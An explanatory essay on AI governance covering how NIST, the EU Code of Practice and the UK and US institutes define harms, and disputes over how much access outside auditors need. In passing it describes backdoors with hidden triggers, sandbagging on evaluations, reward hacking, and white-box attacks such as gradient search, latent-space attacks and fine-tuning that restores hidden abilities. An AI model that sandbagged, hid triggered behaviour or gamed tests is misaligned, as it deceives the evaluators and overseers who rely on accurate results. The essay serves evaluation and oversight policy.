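The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a sister agency, had published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and sorts harms by who or what suffers them. Harm to people includes damage to an individual's rights, safety or livelihood, discrimination against a group, and damage to society, such as to democratic participation. Harm to organisations includes lost money, breached security and damaged reputations. Harm to ecosystems includes damage to the environment and to connected systems such as global finance. The framework therefore covers both a biased hiring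 tool and a model that helps crash a stock market. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write further guidance, and NIST asked for comments that winter. Some respondents thought about harm in terms of what a model can do. Apollo Research defined evaluation as measuring a system's capabilities, its propensities (how likely it is to use them in different settings) and its alignment with human intentions. IAPS, a Washington think tank, asked in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* for plans and thresholds for responding to dangerous abilities involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Gruetzemacher et al. (2024), in *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, traced this "evals" school to cybersecurity. Security specialists expect an intelligent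 opponent to look for the one flaw they missed, which helps explain why evaluators care about the worst a model can do.

Two documents followed in July 2024. One applied the framework to generative AI and kept its breadth, listing twelve risks that included help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, false statements, harmful bias, environmental damage and copyright infringement. The other, a draft guide called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covered only deliberate misuse, such as building biological weapons, attacking computer networks or generating sexual images of children. It recommended that developers anticipate such misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk and manage it before release.

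The guide covers only misuse, so it excludes discrimination by software that is being used as intended, however many people it affects. A retailer whose screening software rejects women, for example, isn't misusing it, since the software is doing what the retailer bought it for. The other document does cover this kind of discrimination. But the misuse guide gave developers guidance in some detail on what to do before release, and no NIST guide of comparable detail did so for discrimination by a general-purpose model.

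More than 70 experts commented. The second draft, in January 2025, added appendices on cyber, chemical and biological risks and asked developers to consider how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Comments on that draft closed in March 2025. A further draft guide, from January 2026, covers how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks but leaves testers to decide which harms to test for.

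### The European list gets shorter

The EU had to be more precise, because its law attaches duties to a category of harm. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines these as risks specific to such models' high-impact capabilities that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they are complying. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly a thousand participants.

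| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Where discrimination stands |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattack; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a second list, for possible consideration |
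| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | An example under fundamental rights, one of five types of risk to consider |

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process in protest at the third draft. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that the draft had made risks to fundamental rights optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act told the Commission that a code of practice should not narrow a law that elected legislators had passed.

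The Act's definition offers a defence of the shorter list. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination isn't, since the software that rated defendants in Broward County was primitive compared with any current model. Whether a general-purpose model discriminates also depends on what somebody asks it to do. Its developer can't test every employer's instructions for ranking applicants the way it can test whether the model explains how to culture a pathogen. The Act also has separate rules for hiring and other sensitive uses.

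The critics have the stronger argument about the text. The Act names fundamental rights in the definition, and one of its recitals gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of the risks covered. The critics are also right that if thousands of employers use the same model, a prejudice it picked up in training affects all of their applicants at once, and an audit of any one employer would miss the scale. The defence also depends on the separate rules for hiring, which the Commission later proposed to postpone.

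The drafters compromised. Under the final Code, a company must consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and work out which of them its model could pose on a systemic scale. The company can no longer ignore rights risks, but it decides for itself whether they are systemic. It must fully assess the four named risks whatever it thinks of them. Outside evaluators, whose role the Code also limits, will have the most to do on those four.

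### Two institutes change their names

Harm to society was one of four priorities that Britain's AI Safety Institute set out when it began in November 2023, along with dangerous capabilities, the security of AI systems and loss of control. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks, especially those with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

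Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that security had been its focus from the start, which largely matches where it had put its effort. There is also a case for specialising, since Britain has regulators for equality and data protection, and an institute staffed by weapons experts is not the obvious place to test hiring software. But those regulators had no comparable arrangement for testing models before release, so when the institute stopped covering bias, no other public body in Britain could look for it at that stage.

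In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In July the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework.

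Bias therefore stayed on the American list with a new meaning. When the center tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, it counted how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. That is a reasonable thing to measure, and it is also a test of bias in what a model tells its users. The government thus treated bias as specific and important enough for a security body to test, but chose which kind to count.

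"Demonstrable" is an odd word for the other items, because nobody had demonstrated a chemical attack planned with a frontier model. Evaluators can demonstrate only what a model is able to do in a test. Discrimination by algorithms, by contrast, had been documented in court cases and published audits for more than a decade.

The narrower mission kept its political support. In its May 2026 *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) notes that frontier companies had recently signed agreements with the center for testing before release, and commends the administration's reported plan to screen models. The letter leaves AI in regulated uses to the agencies that already oversee them, a division of labour close to the one in the European Code.

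### Three disagreements about harm

People who argue over these lists are usually arguing about three things at once. The first is whether a harm has to have happened already to count. A man whom police arrest because of a false face match can complain, sue and testify, and an auditor can work backwards from his case. Nobody can sue over an epidemic that hasn't started, so the case for counting it will always look weaker by ordinary standards of evidence. But to anyone trying to prevent such a harm, waiting until there is a victim will always look too late.

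The second question is whether harm falls on an identifiable group. Discrimination law compares one group's treatment with another's, as the impact ratio does. A model that endangered everybody equally would have a ratio of exactly 1.0 and pass, however great the danger. Frontier-risk evaluators count deaths and damage across a whole population, and their total is the same whether the losses are spread evenly or all fall on people who were already poor and badly treated.

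The third is whether to measure how often a harm occurs or how severe it is. Frequent harms produce statistics, but a severe harm may happen only once, and some severe harms can't be undone.

These three distinctions don't always line up. A wrongful arrest is a realised harm to someone in an identifiable group, but it is rare and severe. Fraud with cloned voices is frequent, but anyone may be a victim. Still, auditors have mostly studied realised harms to particular groups, which recur often enough to be counted, while evaluators have mostly studied possible, severe harms to everyone. So each side's list of harms looks to the other as though it was written to exclude their concerns.

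### How an assumed probability changes the order

One way to compare both kinds of harm on a single scale is to calculate expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose, using invented figures, that biased screening tools wrongly reject 20,000 job applicants a year and that a government considers 1,000 such rejections as bad as one death. The yearly harm is then equivalent to 20 deaths. Suppose also that an attack planned with an AI model would kill 100,000 people.

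| Assumed chance of the attack in a year | Expected deaths from the attack | Harm from hiring, in equivalent deaths | Larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 | The attack |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 20 | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 20 | Hiring |

The ranking of the two harms reverses when the chance of an attack is one in 5,000. Nobody can tell from past events whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, because the attack has never happened. The number of rejections treated as equal to one death matters as much. If 100 rejections are as bad as one death, the harm from hiring rises to 200 and ranks first even in the top row.

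The next dollar should not automatically go towards preventing the larger harm. If the chance of the attack is one in 1,000, its expected harm is five times that of the wrongful rejections in hiring. But if an audit programme would prevent half of those rejections, and an equally expensive evaluation programme would cut the chance of the attack by a tenth, each would prevent the equivalent of ten deaths.

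Critics reject the method as well as the numbers. Their simplest objection is that whoever supplies the probability decides the outcome, and the people best placed to supply it work for AI companies or for organisations founded to worry about catastrophe. They also object that a large enough disaster outweighs any present harm, however unlikely the disaster is. If the death toll is raised to eight billion, an annual chance of one in 100 million gives an expected loss of 80 deaths a year, which outweighs the harm to all the rejected applicants in the example.

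Another objection to the exchange rate is that it treats a right as a quantity that can be traded. Refusing to interview a woman because she is a woman is illegal, and an employer can't excuse it by pointing to a greater benefit elsewhere, yet the exchange rate counts it as a thousandth of a death. The rate also conflicts with Data & Society's insistence on starting from people's own accounts of harm, because the applicants have no say in what the rate is.

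Defenders of the calculation can correctly reply that a government which refuses to compare harms will still divide its budget, and so will compare them without admitting it. This is a better reason to set out the assumptions than to rely on the answer. The calculation is useful for showing how much of a conclusion comes from one guess. But it fails as a way to rank harms in the cases where people most want a ranking, because the uncertainty in the probability is far wider than the gap between the harms. Many evaluators don't use it anyway. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb, for example, needs no estimate of how likely misuse is.

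### Safety problems that had already happened

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had worked on the audits of face analysis, and Roel Dobbe, a Dutch engineer, questioned whether the two kinds of harm were so different. Their *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* takes its title from a 2016 paper that had helped define AI safety as a technical field. The earlier paper described five ways a machine might depart from its designer's intentions, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (a side effect). It might cover up a mess to count the room as clean (reward hacking). It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), meet conditions unlike those it was trained in (distributional shift), or do work that takes too much effort for a person to check (the problem of oversight).

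Raji and Dobbe compared this vocabulary with real failures of deployed AI. They found that the vocabulary described many of these failures, but that engineers would need to look at the people and organisations around a system to understand why it or its safety measures failed.

The hospital software that selected patients by predicted cost fits their reading well. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software did only what they had asked, which was to predict cost. AI safety researchers call this failure a badly specified objective, fairness researchers call it poor construct validity, and an auditor would call it racial discrimination.

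The technical vocabulary leaves out human and company decisions that contribute to harm, as the death of Elaine Herzberg shows. In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One cause was the software, which had not been designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. But Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The safety driver was looking at a phone. A laboratory test of the software could have found the flaw in how it handled pedestrians, but not Uber's braking and staffing decisions or the driver's distraction.

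This rereading weakens the claim that present harms are a separate subject from AI safety. It also gives frontier-risk evaluators a record of actual failures, which they otherwise lack, and from which they can learn how safeguards break down inside companies. But they can't use it to predict new failures, because past accidents show only what earlier systems could do, and the dangers that worry evaluators most depend on abilities those systems didn't have.

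## The dispute over how much access a tester needs, 2024 to 2026

### What questions and answers miss

Testing Uber's software would not have revealed the company's own mistakes. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued more broadly that auditors can't rigorously audit an AI model if they can only query it and read its answers, and that companies could safely give them much more access. All publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on this black-box access, with at most a few documents added. Casper and colleagues feared that this practice would become a rule. Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, had already claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs.

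Their first premise is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. These odds also assume the tester thought of the question. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, is harder to find because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

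Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them. If a chatbot refuses to describe how to make a nerve agent, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that screens its answers. A tester who can't switch off the filter doesn't learn what the model would tell someone who got past the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

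These premises concern what an auditor may conclude when a test finds no failure. An auditor who finds one can prove it without access to the system's internals, just as people could accept the results of *Gender Shades* without seeing Microsoft's code. The argument is therefore strong against a company that cites a black-box test as proof of safety, but much weaker against a newsroom that uses one to document discrimination.

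### What internals add

Gradients let a tester search for failures in a promising direction instead of guessing. The resulting attacks on language models are often strings of gibberish that no person would think to type. Even a little internal information can help. In the example above, if the dangerous answer began with a distinctive word, a tester who could see the probability of every possible next word could read the one-in-10,000 figure from a single query.

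A latent-space attack alters a model's activations directly instead of changing its input. Some failures are easier to trigger this way, and a model that withstands such attacks will probably withstand ordinary ones too. But a failure found this way may be a false alarm, because the attack may produce activations that no real input would cause.

Interpretability tools can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Comparing answers can reveal cases where it does. But if the auditor can't tell from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model isn't adapting to the difference.

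Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has hidden, sometimes with only a few harmful examples. An auditor has to use it sparingly, because enough of it would teach the model the ability instead of revealing it.

Access to a model's internals may also help testers address sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes METR's admission that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

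Casper and colleagues concede that attacks written by people are among the most effective against language models, and that interpretability is still immature. Researchers developed some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones, so a black-box tester can get some of the benefits of internal access. The case for white-box access also rested on results from open models, with little direct evidence from the closed models that matter most. As late as January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

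### What records and staff add

Company documents help an auditor choose tests and trace faults to their source. An auditor who knows that a developer trained its model on the judgments of an unrepresentative group can look for the biases that group was likely to pass on. Internal test results show what the company has already tested and how it responded to what it found.

The meaning of a test result can depend on what was in the training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, recall a well-known demonstration in which GPT-4 drew a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. Programmers had posted a collection of TikZ animals online, so an outsider couldn't tell whether similar drawings had been in the training data or whether GPT-4 had generalised as strikingly as it seemed to.

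A developer's staff know things about a model that nobody has written down. After the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested one of Anthropic's models, the company said it "could have helped ARC be more successful" if it had known more about the audit plan. Anthropic's researchers knew the model well enough that they could have suggested better ways to elicit its behavior.

### Theft, secrecy and staff time

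Companies have serious reasons to refuse deeper access. The weights of a leading model are expensive to produce, and anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Lesser forms of access can also reveal information, as when researchers used next-word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Providing access also takes skilled employees' time, often in the busy weeks before a release. Casper and colleagues suspect that companies also want to avoid a thorough audit because it could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to lawsuits.

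Casper and colleagues propose reducing the risk of theft by letting auditors work on the model without taking it away. A company could let auditors run their own procedures on its servers through an interface, or invite them into a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and has more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest would add legal protection, as they do in finance. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

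The interface is hard to build. Giving an auditor a small subset of the weights might be harmless, but giving the products of weights and activations might let the auditor reconstruct the model. Someone would also have to rule on disputed requests.

Charnock and colleagues' reply about staff time is less convincing. They suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and a single employee to coordinate each evaluation. But they acknowledge that the security measures need experienced staff, whom a company may lack or be unable to spare. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' own association, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's claims or supplement its expertise.

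### Secrets on both sides

The usual security measure of keeping a model on the company's servers lets the company, in principle, record every question an evaluator asks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists activity logs and company-managed devices among the possible terms of an access agreement, and warns that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence.

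Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same two sets with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
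|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and protecting secrets |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods and scoring rules | The exact model version, a version without safeguards, training data, internals |

Evaluators hide their questions partly to keep them out of the next model's training data. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions but not on their fully private set. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous if leaked. Cheating would also be easier for an AI company than it was for Volkswagen, which had to write software that recognised an emissions test, because the AI company usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the system.

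One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, if both can agree on one. Another is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs a computation without letting the machine's operator look inside. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, demonstrated the enclave approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that the demonstration used GPT-2, an old and very small model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of a confidential test. The method also revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

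By August 2026 Google DeepMind had taken part in a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was a current commercial product when the method was developed. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that in this test "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The collaborators published the method but no score. This is progress for fixed sets of questions, but it falls far short of supporting weeks of elicitation, in which an evaluator keeps changing the tools and needs help when something breaks.

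The best objection to hiding tests from the company is that evaluators need its help, as Anthropic's remark about ARC suggests. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information, and accept that they may waste time rediscovering what the company already knows. They also propose the much simpler step of giving each model version an arbitrary identification number. Outsiders could then check whether the public had received the version that evaluators tested, without the company disclosing anything about the model's design.

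### Three access levels and the word "appropriate"

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It says "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but does not specify what each would include. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill in these details. They treated access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, then combined them into three levels.

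| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to versions with and without refusals, the model's written reasoning, a switch for the filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, next-word probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards the evaluator's own objective, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, how the filters work | Deployment settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
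| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |
| Reading of the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

More access on one dimension can partly make up for less on another. An evaluator who can see next-word probabilities, for example, needs fewer repeated queries and so less time. But documentation alone will not reliably expose a backdoor, and a thousand pages of internal reports are of little use to someone who has a week to read them and test the model.

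Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as black-box access with minimal information, but it gives evaluators more than they often received. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In another case, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. AL1's 20 days come from the Code, under which that is long enough for most evaluations, so AL1 is closer to what companies ought to do under the Code than to what they do now.

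AL2 has a different weakness, which is that there may never have been an evaluation with all the access it includes. Charnock and colleagues assembled it from separate precedents, such as fine-tuning in one case and next-word probabilities in another. They argue that companies could offer it now. They matched the levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they caution that "best practice" won't always be enough to comply.

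### When a regulator asks

The European Commission can demand more access than the Code promises to private evaluators. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission may evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. It may request a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs, and any level of access the company gives its own employees. It may also order the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This deals with the evaluator's half of the mutual privacy problem by law, though the Commission would still need a way to check that the company had obeyed. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

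Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, had welcomed the logging clause in the March draft but complained that outside experts would not have to declare conflicts of interest. The final text requires them to. Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test models with and without their safeguards. The final text doesn't mention models without safeguards, although employee-level access should normally include them where they exist.

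Access must still be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but here the Commission makes the first judgment about what is appropriate, whereas a company that invites a private evaluator makes that judgment itself. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these powers, so they don't help newsrooms, or non-profits that the Commission hasn't appointed.

### The evaluators' own minimum

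Evaluators working by invitation have little bargaining power, because a company that dislikes their terms can walk away. In December 2025 a network of such evaluation organisations, the AI Evaluator Forum, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's launch in San Diego, lists speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce itself, a non-profit research lab. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists as its first three authors Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the American government's testing centre, Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster.

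AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. An evaluator testing whether a chatbot gives medical advice would therefore need less access than one looking for hidden goals. The standard also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the company's earlier test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

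"Sufficient" is nearly as open to dispute as "appropriate", but tying access to the question being tested gives an evaluator grounds to say that the access provided cannot support a particular conclusion. A shared minimum could also strengthen evaluators' bargaining position if they turn down work that falls below it, though that may be hard for a small non-profit that depends on a company for its next evaluation.

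Readers of an evaluation need to know what access the tester had, whichever standard applied. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed that each report state who the auditors were, what they covered, how they tested, which resources they could use, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. They found that most existing reports left out important context, including conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model. An audit card documents a test much as a model card documents a model, and both depend on the honesty of whoever fills them in.

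### Testing without permission

Algorithm auditors complain instead that these arrangements all begin with somebody in authority choosing the tester. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that independence depends on who controls the model access, computing power and data, and on whether testers can publish, repeat and continue their work. It applies these questions to Kenya's part in an international exercise on testing AI agents. Kenya got its access through the exercise, and there is no public record of how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

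Auditors can test a released chatbot without an invitation, but the company may close their accounts. Terms of service written to stop misuse often prohibit what red-teamers do, such as trying to get past the safeguards. The 2020 ruling in *Sandvig v. Barr* reduced the risk of prosecution for testers but did not require companies to allow testing.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise two safe harbours, one legal and one technical. The legal one would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed established rules for disclosing what they found. The technical one would protect their accounts, either by letting an independent body such as a university approve researchers or by giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Longpre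 and colleagues thought companies' own researcher programmes were no substitute, because the company decides who gets in.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and the company can't easily tell the difference during an attack. The proposal handles this fairly well, since it protects people according to how they behave and what they do with their findings, but it can't stop a company from withdrawing its promise. Safe harbours also don't give testers access to a model's internals or to unreleased models, so they would do little to help someone measure the most a model can do. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that a later workshop repeated the call for legal protection. The workshop's keynote speaker, Rumman Chowdhury, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

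Testers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and another group of colleagues borrowed from software security, where researchers have long had standard ways to report bugs. They proposed a common form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. One attack often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. Attacks developed on open models, for example, had also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Accepting a broad range of flaws also lets auditors report discrimination, since an ordinary security programme would probably reject a report that a chatbot ranks women lower than men.

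### A legal right to platform data

Testing a product doesn't show how people use it. A sock-puppet account can show what a platform recommends to an invented teenager, but not how many real teenagers saw the same thing.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines. These services must let eligible researchers, including those at non-profits, use public data, such as posts and view counts, to study systemic risks. For internal data, researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The platform may object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. This second route opened in October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

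The first enforcement concerned public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain this data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. The fine also covered X's paid blue check marks and its advertising archive, so €120 million was not the penalty for breaching Article 40 alone. The Commission was punishing a company for the kind of terms of service that had once made American researchers fear prosecution.

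The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026. The Act's additional duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a service of its designation, so researchers should soon be able to apply for data about ChatGPT. It is still uncertain how much of what people do with a chatbot will count as search.

### Three teams study conversations they never saw

Anthropic (2026) tried a voluntary version of researcher access that spring, letting three outside teams design studies of how people use Claude. The company believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders using an AI company's own usage data. The teams came from Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, which was also studying Anthropic's internal research that year.

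A researcher could write a question such as "what task is the user working on?" Claude answered it for each conversation in a sample, and Anthropic's software grouped similar answers and counted them. The researchers received descriptions of the groups and the number of conversations in each, but never saw the conversations themselves. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from the ordinary chat service, and METR studied about the same number from Claude Code, the programming tool.

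Stanford's team found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggested that newer models save users more time. Outsiders could not have learned any of this by querying Claude.

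Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes what the company controlled. It chose teams it already knew and trusted. Its legal and privacy staff reviewed every study design, and other employees checked every group description before releasing it. They altered or removed groups accounting for 4.3% of Stanford's conversations, 3.9% of Oxford's and 3.0% of METR's, mainly because the descriptions explained how users got around safeguards. They also removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading groups. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential information and research accuracy, so the teams could publish conclusions the company disliked.

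Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. In two weeks, the specialists identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

These terms are good for studying common behaviour but less useful for studying rare harm. The software dropped any group with too few conversations or users, so a serious problem affecting a handful of people might not appear in the results. Claude's judgments are another weakness, because it will find a fault in every conversation if researchers ask it to. Anthropic's own researchers would normally spend weeks rewording such questions, but the outside teams had to practise on WildChat, a public collection of chats that contains more casual and creative use. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations.

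The researchers couldn't read the conversations to check. Anthropic says the privacy protections also made the pilot slow and expensive, and it has not yet decided how far to expand it.

### Five kinds of access to one hiring model

Suppose the invented retailer's model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, and therefore to many women, because the people who graded its answers in training preferred unbroken work histories. Each kind of access would reveal a different part of the problem.

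| Access | What a tester could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Using the released model without permission | Matched applications get different scores when only the career break differs | Why this happens |
| Querying the model before release | The same difference, before any applicant suffers from it | How employers will use the model |
| Internals | Whether the model associates a career break with being a woman, and whether that affects the score | Where it learned the association |
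| Company records and staff | What the graders preferred, and whether anyone at the company noticed | How many applicants it affected |
| Data on real use | How often people ask the model to rank applicants | The cause, and any cases too rare to form a group |

Anthropic's pilot would probably have missed this retailer because it excluded customers on its business plans and those who connect Claude to their own software, which is how a company would normally screen 2,000 applications. None of the five would supply the interview rates for men and women that an auditor uses to calculate the impact ratio. The AI company doesn't have those figures, so an auditor would still have to get them from the retailer.

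## The dispute over what a test result shows, 2023 to 2026

### Effects, scores and abilities

Even a tester with all five kinds of access would have to decide what the results meant. Algorithm auditors think they understand a system when they know what it does to people. Fairness researchers want to know what its scores measure. Frontier-risk evaluators want to know what it could do if someone tried to draw out its abilities, and what it tends to do when no one does. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, an auditor can establish that the invented retailer interviewed 12% of the men and 7% of the women without learning whether the model could run a cyberattack.

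In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, try to fit these ideas into one scheme with three layers of testing, which they illustrate with misinformation. A capability test measures how often a chatbot gets facts wrong. A study of human interaction examines whether people believe the wrong answers, which depends on who is asking and how the product presents the answers. A study of systemic impact looks for effects on public knowledge, which depend partly on whether a country has trusted fact-checking institutions. The researchers call capability tests critical but insufficient.

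Weidinger and colleagues also collected every evaluation they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few studied users or society. Three quarters covered only text, four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video. The imbalance has a practical cause as well as an intellectual one, because a company can run a capability test before release, while many effects on society appear only afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies until those effects appear, but these are much weaker evidence than an auditor's count of rejected applicants.

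### From a concept to a score

Whichever layer researchers study, they have to turn an idea such as "misleading" or "dangerous" into a number. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes evaluating generative AI a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts like ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Most of the paper's authors work at Microsoft. Its authors include Chouldechova and Jacobs, who with Wallach had brought construct validity into fairness research.

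The paper describes four levels between an idea and a score, using text that demeans social groups as its worked example. The last column, which is not from the paper, applies the same levels to a frontier-risk evaluation.

| Level | Demeaning text | Dangerous help with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by text that demeans a group | Everything people mean by a model being dangerous in biology |
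| Systematized concept | The number of times an answer compares women, people over 40 or disabled people to animals, objects or diseases | How much the model raises a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory tasks |
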